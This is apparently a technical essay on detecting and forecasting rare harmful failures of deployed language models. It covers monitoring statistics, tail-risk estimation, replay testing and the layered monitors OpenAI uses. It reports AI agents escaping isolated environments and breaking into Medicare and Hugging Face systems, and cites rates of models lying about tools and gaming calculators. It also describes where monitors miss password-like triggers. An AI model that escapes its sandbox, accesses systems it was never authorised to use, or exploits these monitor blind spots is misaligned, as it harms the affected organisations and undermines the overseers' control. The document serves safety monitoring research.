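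For a fixed amount of reviewing, the estimate varies least when reviewers select each output with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being a failure. Here a flagged output is about 8,900 times as likely to be a failure as an unflagged one, so the best selection rate for it is about 94 times as high. Reading all flagged outputs and 1% of the rest comes close to that ratio.

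Dropping the unflagged outputs is a mistake, even though almost all of them are fine. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* describes a similar mistake in active learning, where a program asks people to label only the inputs that a classifier is least certain about, so changes among the inputs the classifier is confident about may go undetected. One of the paper's strategies randomly varies the certainty threshold for requesting a label, so that people occasionally label inputs the classifier is more confident about.

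The operator should also chart the unflagged sample separately, because even one failure there is strong evidence of a change. The weighted total would mix that failure with the ordinary variation among flagged failures. At the baseline rate, reviewers would find a failure in the unflagged sample about once in 100 million outputs. If a new kind of failure that the grader misses raised the overall rate to 1 in 10,000, they would find one after 1.1 million outputs on average.

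### Combining human and automatic labels

The risk monitor of Zhang and colleagues uses a small sample of human verdicts to correct an automatic grader that judges every output. It estimates the failure rate as the grader's flag rate plus the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts in the sample.

For rare failures, this correction can be worse than ignoring the grader. Suppose people review a random 100,000 of 10 million outputs. Their labels alone give the failure rate with a standard error of 1 per 100,000, which is as large as the baseline rate. Including the grader's verdicts raises the standard error to 10 per 100,000, because the correction depends on the number of false flags in the sample, which is about 100, give or take 10.

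A refined version can give the automatic verdicts less weight, but in this example even the best weight reduces the variance by less than 1% compared with human labels alone. Having the same people review the flagged outputs is much more useful.

In *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget*, people label the inputs that a classifier is unsure about. The classifier labels the ones it is sure about and learns from its own answers. This provides extra labels without extra human work, but nobody checks them. A grader trained this way could confidently label every case of a new failure as a good output and become more confident in its mistake.

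### Detecting harm without labels

Some methods use no labels after release. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which needs labels, by training a second model to predict the size of the main model's error from the input alone.

On labelled data collected before release, they choose one cut-off for the true error and another for the predicted error. An input above the second cut-off counts as flagged. They search for the pair of cut-offs that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. During use, the detector calculates a lower bound on the share of large errors:

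lower bound = share of inputs flagged − share of false flags before release − margins for chance

An alarm sounds when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the corresponding share before release. The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as false flags do not become more common during use. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this condition is always met exactly, but they found only small violations in their tests.

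The evaluation used more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averages the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second model predicted errors poorly, explaining only 10% to 26% of their variation, but it ranked inputs well enough to be useful. On US census records, with models trained on one state and tested on others, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts and the simpler version detected 1%.

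The errors in these tests were far from rare. In an illustration of the method, the large errors are the worst 5% to 50%. In the standing example, 99% of the grader's flags are false, far above the 20% limit. The bound used for the pre-release data is also very wide for rare failures. With a 5% error allowance, it would need about 150 million labelled examples to shrink its margin to 1 in 10,000.

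This method can miss a new failure in two ways. The lower bound excludes large errors that the second model does not flag, so if that model misses all the new failures, the bound stays valid but does not rise. The second model also uses only the input, so its predictions do not change when a server fault corrupts answers to ordinary questions.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* proposes a simpler signal, the share of inputs that fall in a classifier's region of uncertainty. In its experiments, monitoring this share caused far fewer false alarms than monitoring the input features and performed about as well as a detector with full labels. However, it doesn't help detect failures where the model is confident.

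### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had to recognise a rare harmful act in a huge volume of records, the same problem it would have with a released product, although this agent was not one.

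Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August and notified the government on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails tabled in the Australian parliament that show what happened after the notification.

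| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach in a review of old records | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 89 |

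A faster control chart would have made no difference, because one break-in was enough to require action. The break-in took 54 days to recognize and another 30 to report. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

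OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun reviewing billions of past agent evaluation and training runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Such searches are slow and expensive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, puts the material at 50 petabytes and the cost at more than $500,000 a day. On 29 September, the review found unauthorised access to a New South Wales government website, which had also happened in June. A chart based on discovery dates would have put both incidents in the wrong month.

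At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said at the same hearing that his company would have notified the government within days. Both statements concern the delay between discovering a breach and reporting it. If OpenAI had sent its email on the day of the discovery, the government would still have learned of the breach 54 days late.

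### OpenAI's current monitoring

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring, which could shorten the time to recognition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models in most places where staff or customers use them, and in every internal setting where a model can use tools. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system checks every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal traffic from the coding tool Codex.

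The system works in stages, similar to the second check described above. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the first stage as a set of activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. A language model then reviews the flagged cases, including the agent's reasoning and use of tools. If it finds them suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that, for sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

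OpenAI skips the probes for its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic and sends both to the reviewing model. That model checks them after every turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory.

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. During the actual incident, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in the evaluations where it began. The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and its engineers already knew what kind of failure to look for. A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began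 to investigate three minutes later. This was also an escape from an isolated environment, so it doesn't show how the monitors handle a different kind of failure.

An earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts among tens of millions of sessions in five months. Many came from staff deliberately testing the agents. The monitor also caught everything employees had reported independently. This is a useful check on its catch rate, but only for failures that people can notice, and it gives no information about failures that both employees and the monitor missed.

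OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, to look for unfamiliar failures. At the failure rates in the standing example, if the probes missed a new failure that occurred in 9 of every 100,000 outputs, a case would reach the reviewing model after about 220,000 outputs on average, provided that those outputs passed through the probes. The reviewing model would still have to recognise it. If a failure happens only once, as with a single break-in, and the probes miss it, this sample has a 95% chance of missing it too.

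## Estimating rare failures before they occur

Charts, tests and reviewers can only count failures that have already occurred. But an operator can also measure how close the model comes to failing on inputs it still handles well. If this closeness follows a regular pattern across inputs, a small test can indicate how often the model will fail over a much larger number of uses.

### The risk behind a clean answer

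Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behaviour. A single safe answer gives little information about this probability, because a query that fails once in 100 tries and one that fails once in a billion will both almost always look safe when tried once.

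*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions, without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so testing one answer per question would not reveal the difference between the two models.

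### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows as a model receives more queries. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, find S, the share of evaluation queries that scored at least as high.
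4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares: ln S = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The paper prints the last formula with the wrong sign in front of b, so code copied from it would give wrong forecasts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect a Gumbel distribution here, but the main support for it is how well the forecasts work.

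In an invented example, a tester measures 1,000 queries and finds these ten highest elicitation probabilities:

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Share of queries at least this risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | −2.03 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 12,000 | −2.24 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 in 20,000 | −2.29 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1 in 50,000 | −2.38 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1 in 80,000 | −2.42 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1 in 100,000 | −2.44 | 0.6% |
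| 7 | 1 in 200,000 | −2.50 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 1 in 250,000 | −2.52 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 in 400,000 | −2.56 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 500,000 | −2.57 | 1.0% |

The fitted line has a = −4.31 and b = −15.73. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so the riskiest query has a forecast score of −0.98, or an elicitation probability of 7%. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should fail about 1% of the time, and the riskiest of a million about 21%. But if the tester had run each of the 1,000 queries only once, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about 0.07%.

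Averaging over the whole fitted line also gives an overall failure rate of about 0.6 per 100,000 queries. The plain average of the 1,000 measured probabilities is much lower, at 0.07 per 100,000. About half of the expected failures come from the riskiest 1 in 17,500 queries, and a sample of 1,000 probably contains none of these.

One measurement can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest query had failed once in 10,000 tries instead of once in 2,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 7% to 2.5%, and the overall failure rate from 0.6 to 0.2 per 100,000.

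### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

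Sampling every query thousands of times would have taken too much compute. For most experiments, the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would output a specific sentence containing the harmful information, which requires no sampling.

The alternative to the line was a log-normal fit, which assumes that all the scores together follow a bell curve. On a base-10 log scale, the average error was 1.7 for the line (a factor of about 50) and 2.4 for the log-normal fit (a factor of about 250). The line underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts and the log-normal fit in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an unsafe model look safe. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the riskiest ones.

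The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The typical error fell from about 100-fold with 100 evaluation queries to about 20-fold with 1,000.

In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 real answers per query and counted those containing a keyword from the harmful instructions. The average log error was only 0.17. But this test was easier, because the method needs at least ten queries that fail within a few hundred tries. In the invented example, probably none of the ten queries would have failed in 500 tries.

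Jones and colleagues warn that forecasts from ten queries depend heavily on which queries are in the evaluation set, and that the set may be too small to show how the riskiest queries behave. They also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Developers could roughly meet this condition by drawing evaluation queries from past use or a small public test, but attackers adapt to a new model and users find new purposes for it. The largest deployments in the study had about a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, so forecasts for a service with billions of queries a day remain untested.

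The fitted line can reveal an unknown trigger if weaker forms of the trigger also raise the risk. For example, a model may become gradually more willing to give dangerous instructions as a request looks more like fiction. Some evaluation queries will then be mild versions of the worst case, and the tester can read the ten riskiest to see what they have in common. A trigger that works like a password has no weaker forms. If 1 input in 100,000 contains it, there is a 99% chance that none of 1,000 evaluation queries does, and a line fitted to those queries describes a different failure.

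### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Forecasts based on one fixed sentence don't count answers that give the same instructions in different words. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a query using importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They collect answers from an altered, unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

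Suppose a model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely in an unsafe version of the model. In 500 answers, the unsafe version gives about 100 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 answers from the original model, the tester would probably see no failures.

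In practice, the correction differs from answer to answer:

estimated probability = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and partly removing it. If they remove too much, the two versions give very different answers, and a few answers with huge corrections dominate the estimate. They therefore blend the two versions' word probabilities or let the original model take over after the first few words. They search these settings for the combination that should give the least noisy estimates.

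The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. In the idealised example above, direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers for the same precision, 2,500 times as many. The 10- to 20-fold saving is smaller partly because the corrections vary between answers and partly because the benchmark had only 10,000 answers per question.

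That benchmark is weak for the rarest failures. For a question with a 1 in 10,000 probability of a harmful answer, it contains one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues left out questions with no harmful answers in the benchmark. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, this removes nine questions in ten, and the benchmark overestimates the probability for the rest at least tenfold. The experiments therefore support the method down to about 1 in 10,000 but provide little evidence about lower rates.

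Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge of harm, and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing will indicate the error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that the method deliberately causes many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This is a particular concern for agents with access to real systems.

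Other researchers use a model's internal activity to estimate how likely rare outputs are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. It argues that an existing method mostly overestimates the probability of rare events because it treats parts of this activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Dorman and colleagues distinguish estimating how often a rare event occurs from exploring what such events look like. An operator choosing which slices to monitor needs to know both.

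### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful questions 25 times each without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of answering harmfully. For the riskiest rewrite of that question, the chance was 19%. A safe result for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the model will respond safely when another user words the same question differently.

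An operator who has already found one failure can use this sensitivity to look for the feature of the prompt that matters, by rewriting the prompt in many ways and measuring each version's risk. This can work even if the original prompt rarely fails, but it can't reveal a trigger that is absent from both the prompt and its rewrites.

Angell and colleagues also used the 7,725 rewritten questions to test forecasting. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. They then used the share of evaluation queries above each risk level to calculate the chance that at least one deployment query would exceed that level. These forecasts were close to what they found in the deployment set.

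However, this test was easy for two reasons. Each question had 25 versions, which were split at random, so almost every question in the deployment set also had several versions in the evaluation set. The deployment set was also only a little over twice as large as the evaluation set. The test shows that the method can forecast the risk of new wordings of familiar questions, but it doesn't show whether the method can do this for new questions.

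### Replaying real conversations

Developers with an existing service can also test a new model on real conversations with the old one. Williams and colleagues cut a conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check the forecast against real traffic. Several of the misbehaviour categories come from a December 2025 OpenAI post on "production evaluations".

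OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results for 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

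Replay was about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It gave the better forecast for only 11 of the 20 categories. However, rates changed a lot in 11 categories, and replay gave the better forecast for 8 of those. The table gives some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | Previous release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
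|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors came from the replay. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the test software and the public service's software, which they say they have since fixed. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

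Replay does not require anyone to guess the trigger. If a trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 inputs, a million replayed conversations contain about ten cases. Suppose the new model fails about half the time on such inputs, producing five failures, and another ten failures occur elsewhere at the baseline rate. The total of 15 is not clearly above the baseline of 10, but the tester can rerun each failed prompt 100 times. The five with the trigger will fail about 50 times each, while a prompt that failed by rare chance will probably never fail again. The reruns take only 1,500 more outputs and largely solve dilution.

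Replay may also reveal failures that occur only when a model does not detect that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, the model identified as tests 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and 99% to 100% of those from ordinary evaluations.

Replayed traffic still lacks some triggers. The study excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so it could not find a failure that depends on an attachment. Old traffic also lacks any kind of request that users start making only after a release. A replay can reveal a fault in the public service's software only if it runs on the same software, and the study's replay did not fully match it.

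Replay is harder when a model uses tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In a trial on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model was given the original session, the code and past tool replies, that share rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

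OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at twice that rate, 200,000 conversations contain only two failures on average. If a tester saw exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often than others and correcting for this afterwards, which would be importance sampling applied to inputs.

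### Near misses

Measurements before release can't cover later changes, but the same idea can be applied to live traffic by monitoring near misses. These include attempts blocked by a filter, answers that a grader scores just below its threshold for harm, and clean answers to queries with a high elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and using it to forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk. In the invented example, about 1 query in 33 million would fail at least half the time, so a service with 100,000 queries a day would receive its first such query after about 330 days on average.

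A chart of near misses can signal much sooner than a chart of failures because near misses are more common. Suppose near misses occur in 1 of every 2,000 outputs at the baseline, 50 times as often as failures. If both become ten times as common, a CUSUM chart of near misses with the usual budget signals after about seven near misses, or 1,400 outputs, while a chart of failures takes 40,000 outputs.

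This advantage depends on failures and near misses rising together. If a password-like trigger takes the model straight from safe answers to harmful ones, the chart of near misses would stay flat even as failures rose by nine per 100,000 outputs. An operator can check whether near misses gave any warning in past incidents. Even if they did, that is little evidence that they would warn of a new kind of failure, so near misses can supplement a chart of failures but not replace it.

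*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* scores how risky an agent's behaviour is on a small set of tasks, and uses extreme value forecasting to predict the worst score in deployment. It also trains agents so that these forecasts become more accurate. This could give developers a better idea of the worst case when they choose safeguards, but only for dangers that the score measures.

### A baseline and slices for the live monitor

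A forecast can give a live monitor a provisional baseline on the day of release, before enough failures have occurred to estimate one. The previous release's rate of lying about tools was 65.0 cases per 100,000, and the replay predicted 198.2 for the new release. A chart still set to the old rate would have raised an alarm almost at once for an increase that had already been predicted. With the forecast as its baseline, the chart could have been used to detect changes after release.

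A bad forecast is also useful if the monitor exposes it quickly. With a baseline of 1.7 per 100,000 turns for calculator hacking and a real rate of 35.2, a CUSUM tuned to detect a tenfold rise would signal after three or four cases, or about 10,000 turns. The alarm would show that the pre-release estimate was wrong, not that the model had changed since release.

Smaller forecast errors are harder to notice, but a baseline that is too low still causes extra false alarms. About half of OpenAI's forecasts were off by a factor of more than 1.5, so an operator should replace the forecast with a measured rate once enough failures have occurred. Forecasts from the ten riskiest queries are usually too inaccurate to use as a baseline and are better used to decide which behaviours need a chart.

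If most of the riskiest queries are in one language or concern one topic, the operator can also chart that slice separately from the first day. Repeated sampling can then help establish its normal failure rate. If the slice has produced only 100 inputs, running each one 1,000 times without a failure would show that the average failure rate on those inputs is below about 3 in 100,000, but not that other inputs in the slice are equally safe. If the model always failed on 1 in 100 inputs in the slice, there would still be a 37% chance that the 100 tested included none of them.

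Stored prompts can also help to distinguish a change in the model from a change in its inputs. Suppose an operator keeps 100 prompts that each fail about 1% of the time, and runs each one 100 times a day through the same software that serves the public, without showing users the outputs. These 10,000 daily outputs would include about 100 failures, give or take 10. If a software fault doubled the failure rate on these prompts, the operator would see it within a day, whereas a live chart tuned to a doubling takes about 630,000 outputs to detect it. If failures rise among users but not on the stored prompts, the inputs have probably changed, or the fault affects only prompts unlike the stored ones.
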